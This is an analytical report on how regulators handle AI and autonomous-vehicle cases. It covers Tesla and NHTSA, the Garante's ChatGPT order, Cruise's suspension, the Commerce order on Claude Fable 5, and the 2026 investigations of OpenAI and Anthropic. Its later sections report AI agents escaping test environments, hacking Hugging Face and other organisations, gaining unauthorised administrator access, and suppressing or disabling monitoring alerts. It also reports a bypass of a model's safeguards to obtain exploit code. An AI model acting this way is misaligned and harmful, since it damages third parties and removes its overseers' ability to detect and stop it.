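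NHTSA also closed the engineering analysis before anyone had shown that the recall worked. Tesla had to answer questions about its updates, but NHTSA had to open a new case and run its own tests to find out whether the updates helped. The ICO's draft order was stricter, because My AI would have stayed off until the ICO confirmed that Snap had met the requirement. For most breaches, a ban would be excessive, and it would be enough to keep the case open until the company supplies test results from before and after the update.

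When a hazard is smaller, a regulator can close the case after the company updates the product. According to the news site Electrek, Tesla released six updates in 2025 while NHTSA was investigating Summon, a feature that had steered cars into parked vehicles when snow blocked the cars' cameras. NHTSA later closed the case. When it closed another inquiry, into cars that braked for no reason, NHTSA said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed, so it could reopen the matter if the danger grew. The EU's rules on reopening AI cases serve a similar purpose.

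Regardless of how NHTSA defined its cases, some evidence was missing. The agency could not assess 131 of the 956 Autopilot crashes, and four of those 131 were fatal. Tesla's cars mostly reported a crash only if an airbag or similar device had deployed, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to police involve airbags, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The public sees even less than NHTSA because redactions in federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the latest deaths, according to Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

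The ICO's main evidence was easier to keep because Snap had saved and dated every version of its assessment. But the decision cites Snap's own log of problem responses for how the chatbot behaved in spring 2023.

### How far this applies to frontier models

Suppose a regulator opens a case because Pellgrave's model P-2 lacks the filter, and three weeks later Pellgrave replaces P-2 with P-3, which has it. The regulator could borrow NHTSA's question and ask whether the filter would have blocked the dangerous requests that P-2 answered. It could define the case as covering any Pellgrave model that passes the framework's hacking threshold, so that the case still covers P-3 and its successors. It could also require Pellgrave to report every related change, with the date and version number. Pellgrave would still have to answer for releasing P-2 without the filter in April.

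NHTSA's statistical methods would be much less useful to a regulator of frontier models. NHTSA had hundreds of crashes to sort into patterns, while the AI regulator wants to prevent even one disaster. It will have to rely more on tests, and ruling out rare failures takes a great many tests. If P-2 helps with an attack once in 10,000 attempts, and P-3 does so at the same rate, there is a 37 percent chance that P-3 will pass 10,000 independent attempts without a failure. The test would need about 30,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

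The regulator would also want to run the same tests on P-2. NHTSA can buy a Tesla and leave the old software on it, but only Pellgrave has P-2, so the regulator would need a preserved copy.

The Autopilot case is an even poorer guide to what happens inside a company. Crashes happen on public roads, where police and other drivers can report them. In September 2026 a petitioner sent NHTSA links to three videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding through school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). People outside Larkfield, the other imaginary developer, could not have seen its engineers give the model, L-4, access to the company's code.

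A more recent NHTSA inquiry is a better precedent for internal use. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to examine the process and technical data behind the certification, and it cited no crash as a reason for opening the case. An AI regulator could likewise request Larkfield's evaluation records on the day the company approves L-4 for extensive staff use, while L-4 is still the model in use.

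## Orders issued before the findings are complete

Some authorities restrict a product before they finish investigating. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order that took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless cars in October 2023. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. The European Commission has tried a slower emergency procedure in a competition case about AI chatbots on WhatsApp.

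| Case | Evidence when the authority acted | Chance to reply | Time to the order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Press reports and the authority's own look at the service | Within 20 days after the order | 10 days after a data leak | A fine after another 583 days, which a court annulled |
| Cruise, California | Video of the crash, and a dispute over what Cruise had disclosed | Meetings with officials, but no hearing before the order | 22 days after the crash | A federal consent order after another 342 days |
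| Claude Fable 5, US | An outside report of a way around the model's safeguards, and an unpublished government assessment | Disputed | 3 days after release | Commerce lifted the order after 18 days |
| WhatsApp, EU | Meta's published terms | Before any order | No order in the first 67 days | Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots for a fee |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, and its president signed an urgent order on 30 March.

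The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) relies mostly on things anyone could have noticed by using ChatGPT. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data. It did not check that users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. The order also stated that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, which is harder to establish in ten days. It found breaches of five articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, according to IRIS Legal Observations.

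OpenAI could reply, or appeal to a court, only after the order had taken effect. The authority had one early internal check. Its president could act alone only if the matter was too urgent to convene the four-member board, and his order would lapse unless the board ratified it within about a month. The board ratified it nine days later. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that the order never explained the urgency. His objection was reasonable, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and the order doesn't say why the board could not meet.

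OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, including a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age gate. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and the Garante let ChatGPT return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

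OpenAI had until 30 September to start using real age verification. Allowing more time for this difficult fix was sensible because Italian users did not have to wait months to regain access to ChatGPT. The drawback was that the first age gate relied on the age users gave, so a ten-year-old could get through by entering an earlier year of birth.

The ninth condition, which caused the most trouble, required OpenAI to run an information campaign across the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them, but the Garante complained that it had not been consulted and that the company's further plans would probably reach too few people. In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for this failure and only €320,000 for the unreported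 data leak. More than a third of the fine was therefore for breaching an obligation that the emergency procedure itself had created. A condition that depends on a later agreement is a poor fit for a temporary order, because the company can't be sure when it has complied.

The Garante's final decision, announced on 20 December, confirmed much of the March order, including the findings about missing information and age checks. Its finding on training data was narrower than the original one. It found that OpenAI had failed to prove that it chose a legal basis before it started processing. The Garante sent the complaint about false information to Ireland's data protection authority. It also credited the urgent order with ending the violations it had found.

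### How delay cost the Garante its fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI because the wrong country's authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a main or sole establishment in the EU deals with one lead authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante brought formal charges. According to guidance from the EU's data protection board, a pending case then moves to the lead authority unless the authority handling it has already made a final decision.

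The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over by that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction, and added that the distinction would force judges to examine a violation before they knew who had the power to rule on it. The court's full reasons show that it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, because it did not need to. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) incorrectly reported the day after the ruling that the court had overturned the substance of the Garante's decision.

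No court has therefore confirmed or refuted the early findings. The judge did not condemn the urgent order, and noted that the GDPR lets national authorities take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection.

If the court is right, the Garante's mistake was taking too long to reach a final decision after its urgent order. It could have issued one itself during the 322 days between that order and the Irish recognition, but restoring the service had removed the pressure to finish. The article *Establish, Then Escape?* calls the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for conduct around a product's launch. The size of that gap depends on what Ireland does, since a transferred case can continue there. The AI Act largely avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving enforcement to the Commission alone.

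### Cruise in California

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw at the meeting ended at the first stop, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video at the meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver behind the wheel.

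Later events largely supported both reasons. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but that connection problems had probably interfered. It also found that the employees had not pointed out the dragging, which is hard to excuse even if the connection failed.

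The federal case was much slower. NHTSA opened an investigation in mid-October 2023, but its consent order came on 30 September 2024, 364 days after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from required crash reports. In November it also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, to filing a false report. These cases concerned what Cruise wrote to NHTSA, so they did not strictly test the DMV's accusation about the meeting, though they make it much more believable.

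The California DMV's suspension removed the danger within weeks, while the federal agency took a year to establish what Cruise had reported and set a penalty. If the DMV had waited for the federal result, the cars could have kept operating without drivers for most of another year. The suspension's weakness was its lack of an end date. Cruise had not regained its driverless permits when its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

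### Interim measures on WhatsApp

The Commission's case against Meta is a useful test of how fast it can act, because the evidence was public from the start. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's tools for businesses, leaving its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. The terms applied in full from 15 January 2026. The Commission opened a competition case on 4 December 2025, and on 9 February 2026 it told Meta in a statement of objections that it intended to impose interim measures. The statement was an accusation, which Meta could answer before the Commission issued any order.

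It took 67 days to reach this stage, and by then the terms had been in full effect for 25 days. Italy's competition authority, which already had an investigation open, acted faster against the same terms. It began its interim procedure in late November and, before Christmas, ordered Meta to suspend them.

The threat of an order had some effect. In March 2026 Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. A company that only stands to lose some market advantage can bargain like this without putting anyone in danger. If a frontier model were helping people carry out attacks, 67 days would be far too long, and the Commission would probably have to use its power under the AI Act to order interim measures before opening a case.

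### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

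The US government caused the suspension, although Anthropic made it global. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

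The letter's legal basis is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on exports that serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. Fable 5's users also receive only its answers, not the model. Commerce's own 2016 guidance says that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

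Rozenshtein (2026) takes a more favourable view in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considers the authority plausible because dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. That bill would have been less necessary if the law already covered people who use a model over the internet. A company other than Anthropic challenged the order in court on 23 June.

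### The evidence against Fable 5

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. If so, Anthropic had some chance to respond before the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

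Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the assessment work belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not conducted a review and that none was required.

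Anthropic spent part of the next two weeks testing the claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, so the government should have checked them independently. If the results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm.

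Commerce lifted the licence requirement on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that this followed security commitments by Anthropic. The company had also trained a new filter. It says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

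The early finding is therefore hard to assess. Someone had clearly bypassed a safeguard, and Anthropic accepted this by fixing it. But the government published no evidence that the technique gave attackers a dangerous new ability, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not. The Fable 5 order only imposed a licence requirement, so it did not require a breach of any safety duty. It was an emergency restriction rather than a punishment for a violation, although the effect was the same for customers who lost access.

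### Punishment without proof

Opponents argue that emergency orders punish a company before anyone has proved anything. The Italian case shows why the objection is serious. When OpenAI appealed against its fine, the court let it postpone payment in return for a guarantee covering the full €15 million. A company that wins its appeal can recover a fine but not four weeks offline. For Fable 5, 18 days was more than a third of the time a typical leading model stays ahead. An authority may also be tempted to use such an order as leverage. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary process for releasing models.

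Defenders reply that an order does limited damage if it is short, narrow and open to quick review. None of the three orders, two American and one Italian, fully met these conditions. The restriction on ChatGPT was short and soon went to the full board, but it covered every use of the service in Italy. Cruise's suspension was narrower, because it still allowed cars with safety drivers, but it could last indefinitely. The Commerce order was short in practice but extremely broad. It covered Mythos 5 even though the reported technique concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and it shut out foreign engineers who might have helped with the repair.

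The reply is still persuasive because narrower orders were available in each case. The Garante could have given OpenAI a week to add a privacy notice before restricting the service. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique, and sought a suspension only if the company refused or failed. If Sacks's account is accurate, Commerce did ask for something like this first, but the public cannot tell what it asked for or how long Anthropic had to answer. A short written request would have settled that dispute and given a judge something to review.

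Three orders are too few to support a general rule, but the findings that lasted concerned facts an official could check quickly: ChatGPT had no age check, and the video showed the robotaxi dragging a pedestrian. The disputed finding about Fable 5 concerned how much a bypass added to what attackers could already do, which required a comparison with other models. Running Amazon's prompts on a few of them might have taken a day, and the result should have been in the file before the letter went out.

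The legal power also has to match the danger. Permit rules suited the DMV because they let it remove driverless cars without stopping supervised tests. Commerce was worried about hacking, but export law made it sort users by nationality, so the order's wording did not bar an American criminal from using Fable 5. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That claim is too strong for a model that runs on a company's own servers, since Anthropic switched Fable 5 off by midnight. But the servers could not separate foreigners from Americans, so only an order that cut off every user could be effective.

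Clear conditions for lifting the restriction also made a large difference. Twelve days after restricting ChatGPT, the Garante told OpenAI which seven changes would get the service restored, and the company made them in 17 days. The FRONTIER Act would require emergency orders to state such conditions from the start.

In Pellgrave's case, the regulator could apply these lessons without taking P-2 offline. Before signing an order, it would run the same hacking tasks on two rival models to find out whether P-2 adds any capability beyond theirs. The order could require the missing filter for 21 days and name the two test logs that Pellgrave must produce. It should also set a date for the final decision, so that restoring normal service does not become a reason to delay the case.

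## The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic since July 2026

Most of the authorities investigating the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 began by demanding documents, while Florida asked a court for immediate restrictions. By early December, California, the European Commission and the FTC had not announced any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were active inside its systems for about two and a half days, until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI said on 26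 August that several models took part, primarily an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration error at Irregular, its testing partner, which gave Claude real internet access in what was meant to be a simulation. Claude then used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

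Both companies have admitted the central events. The legal disputes are mostly about whether the companies took reasonable precautions, whether they misled the public, and which laws apply to a model that is still being tested.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by 6 September. He very probably served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, though reports disagree about whether he did so in September or October. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says that he served it "yesterday", and *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Grande, 2026) dates the announcement to 1 October.

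Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena and 126 days after the attack ended. At least eight other states were already suing the company, but over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. California's lawsuit is the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

California makes two claims against OpenAI, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable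 number of people.

To support both claims, California alleges a pattern of incidents before and after July. It says that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and that other OpenAI agents gained administrator access to critical parts of the company's own infrastructure. It also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

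In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time it was sued. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the number counts losses of control. These were not necessarily similar attacks, since an agent could get out of its test environment without breaking into anything. The difference between 27 and 80 still matters to the claim about misleading statements if OpenAI's public reports appeared to be complete.

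OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

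The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some basis. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other labs' failures do not make OpenAI's testing safe. They might hurt its defence, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that other labs also found.

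### Why the state relied on older laws

Neither of California's two claims is a direct claim under SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. This is probably partly because a loss of control is a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either from the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's October report might come closer to meeting the definition, which also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. An agent that suppresses alerts during ordinary work inside the company could be such a case. The state would have to prove both the deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, and that would take much more evidence than a missing alert.

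The Unfair Competition Law is easier than SB 53 to use against misleading statements. SB 53 has a good-faith defence. Under the older law, the state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. The older law also lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 indirectly.

The maximum penalty varies widely depending on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed as a violation by each defendant, the total would be $88 million. California courts have often counted the number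 of people misled, which could produce an even higher total.

The injunction California wants may matter more than the penalties. The state has asked the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for corrective orders, so the state had a good reason to use an older law even if it could have proved a breach of SB 53.

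The nuisance claim is harder to assess. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, outweighs the testing's social value. The known damage at Hugging Face was much smaller. A court can order someone to stop a dangerous activity before the most serious harm occurs, but it will need evidence that the danger continues.

California's most useful allegation concerns 20 September, after OpenAI had announced tighter security. California says that an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until staff intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had improved its detection more than its ability to stop an agent. A judge could order OpenAI to add an automatic shutdown without deciding whether all of its earlier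 testing was unlawful.

California may also have had a contractual claim against OpenAI. Bonta helped approve the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement, relaying a Politico report. If the agreement covers models in testing and the committee never reviewed the research model, the state could try to enforce the agreement without first proving a public nuisance.

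### Suing before the evidence arrives

Bonta sued OpenAI with little evidence from inside the company, by his own account. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), relaying CyberScoop, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state also says OpenAI did not answer detailed questions about the incidents and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times.

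Both accounts could be partly true. A company can give several briefings and still withhold the logs that would let an investigator check them.

By suing, the state can seek the documents it subpoenaed through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, and can also ask for an injunction. It could instead have asked a court to enforce the subpoena and decided later whether to sue, which would have delayed the accusation until someone had read the logs. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that the public may see little of it if the two sides settle before trial.

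A short intermediate finding could have helped here. If Bonta's office had sent OpenAI a written summary of its evidence and allowed 15 days for a reply, OpenAI would have had to say which of the 80 incidents it disputed and which questions it had already answered. The lawsuit would then have come on day 141 instead of day 126. Since OpenAI already admits the attack, the extra time would have been useful mainly for the claims about its monitoring and public statements.

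The lawsuit also relies heavily on OpenAI's disclosures. According to Mint, OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain. If each disclosure becomes another allegation, the company's lawyers may advise it to publish less. Lower penalties for self-reporting, like the FEC's, would reduce that risk, provided the regulator denied them to a company that publishes 27 incidents while knowing of 80.

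### The European Commission's requests

The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August and another account gives 24 August, so on either date the requests went out within 47 days of the end of the Hugging Face attack.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The office then followed the panel's advice and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek reports that the Commission had sent each company two requests, which would be consistent with one in August and one in October. Bloomberg mentions only the October contacts.

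The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November, up to 46 days after it sent the October questions. Almost exactly the same time passed between Bonta's subpoena and his lawsuit.

Both authorities spent nearly seven weeks on a round of questions, but the Commission has more power to get complete answers because it can fine a company for misleading or partial ones. The replies are not public, so nobody outside the Commission and the companies can judge whether the threat of a fine produced better evidence than California's subpoena.

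On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Punto Informatico had called the requests an investigation in October. The two descriptions are compatible, because the Commission can collect evidence for months before it opens proceedings.

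If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 January 2027 and works at the median pace of its completed cases against large platforms, it will issue preliminary findings in September 2027 and any fines in October 2028. The platform cases fell under different laws, and the two companies' admissions should save some time. The Commission would first have to decide whether the AI Act covers the tests.

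### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Some legal experts therefore argue that the Act does not apply to a model that its developer is still testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

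This interpretation has practical appeal because it would stop a company from escaping the law by calling its model a test version after the model has attacked someone. But it is difficult to reconcile with the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is hard to apply to an accidental escape.

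The Commission has another argument that does not depend on the escape. Article 55 requires companies with systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, as well as the risks of selling and using them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The alleged breach would then be OpenAI's decision to run the test without adequate precautions, and the Hugging Face incident would be evidence of the result.

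The companies can reply that Article 55 covers development only for models that eventually reach the market, and that a general duty cannot override a specific exemption. On that reading, a research model that OpenAI never sells would remain outside the Act. The Commission might answer that OpenAI already sells systemic-risk models, and that the word "development" would mean very little if the duty began only after development had ended. This is probably the Commission's better argument, though no court has ruled on it.

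The answer may differ for each model. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a test of two models, "one of which was not released to the public". If the other was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. The Commission should therefore establish which model carried out each important step in the attack, and whether European customers could use that model that day. It can ask for both in a request for information.

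Both companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, in which they promise to reduce risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can compare their conduct with these specific promises. But the code is about the Act's duties, and signing it does not clearly extend those duties to activities that the Act exempts.

OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its July conduct would be retroactive, because the attack ended 20 days before the Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules on 2 August. The duties themselves, however, had applied since August 2025. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the inadequate risk assessment continued after it gained that power, and the alleged escape on 20 September might help it do so.

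This dispute matters beyond the current cases. Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the opening example, let its engineers use L-4 for three weeks before any outside evaluator saw it. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission could do nothing under the AI Act about those three weeks until L-4 was released. Legislators could avoid this problem by stating that the duties to contain a model and report its escape begin during training, and that duties that concern customers begin at release.

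### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit alleges that they concealed ChatGPT's dangers, particularly from parents and children. On 28 September, Uthmeier cited the hacking incidents in asking for a temporary injunction before trial. Among other restrictions, it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

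In WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that when a Florida statute expressly lets the state seek an injunction, the state must show only a substantial likelihood that it will win and does not have to prove that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

That standard includes the probability of a violation (p) from the formula for acting early, but leaves out the harm a restriction would prevent (H) and the damage it would do if the company is innocent (C). The standard is tolerable for a measure that does little damage, such as a warning to users, but it is a poor basis for stopping all model development, which could cost OpenAI billions and would also stop work on safer models.

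The evidence for that part of the request is also indirect. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Uthmeier cites public reports of the incidents, a former researcher's resignation statement, and remarks by Altman and other technology leaders about the need to cooperate on safety. Altman's support for stronger rules is weak evidence that OpenAI broke an existing rule.

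OpenAI replied that on 25 September, three days before the motion, it had announced a pause in training its most capable models, and that it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. The pause reduces the immediate danger but lets OpenAI decide when to end it. A narrower order could require the company to notify the court, say, 14 days before resuming and to submit an independent assessment of the new safeguards.

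The judge had not ruled on the motion as of late September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. If the judge grants only the restrictions for children, the ruling will have little bearing on the hacking incidents, because Florida made its allegations about children before July.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts differ on when the inquiry began. Myrow says it followed the Hugging Face attack, while NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, says it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. If Reuters is right, the hacking incidents probably widened an existing consumer protection inquiry.

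On 14 October, 93 days after the attack ended, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later demands will go to outside organisations.

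Irregular, an outside organisation, may have its own records of the configuration error that gave Claude internet access, so the FTC could check Anthropic's explanation against them. The agency also expects to examine METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It will need to make clear that it wants evidence and isn't accusing the evaluators, or they may become reluctant to evaluate models.

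The FTC had not announced a finding of "reason to believe" by mid-November, when Myrow described the inquiry as open and warned that such investigations can take years. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks. He may be right, but he would vote on whether to bring a complaint and could later help decide whether the companies broke the law. Commissioners would do better to keep such views to themselves until staff have finished collecting evidence.

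### The routes compared

The table counts days from 13 July, when the Hugging Face attack ended.

| Route | First formal step | Latest reported position | Evidence | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, against OpenAI | Subpoena on day 79, after opening an investigation by early September | Lawsuit filed on day 126 | OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, but few internal documents, by the state's account | None |
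| European Commission, both companies | First requests for information by day 47 | Replies received on day 134; proceedings may open in December or January | Written replies, not public | None |
| Florida, against OpenAI | Request for an injunction on day 77, in an earlier lawsuit | Awaiting a judge in late September | Mostly public reports and statements | None reported |
| FTC, both companies | Demands for information on day 93 | Inquiry open in mid-November | Not public | None announced |

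California was the quickest to make a formal accusation over the incidents. The Commission asked questions sooner but had made no accusation by early December. California sued in less time than an FEC complaint waits, on average, to be taken up by a staff lawyer. It is difficult to tell which approach is better until a judge has tested California's evidence. The early lawsuit will have saved months if most of the claims survive, but the Commission's slower start will look more sensible if they fail for lack of documents.

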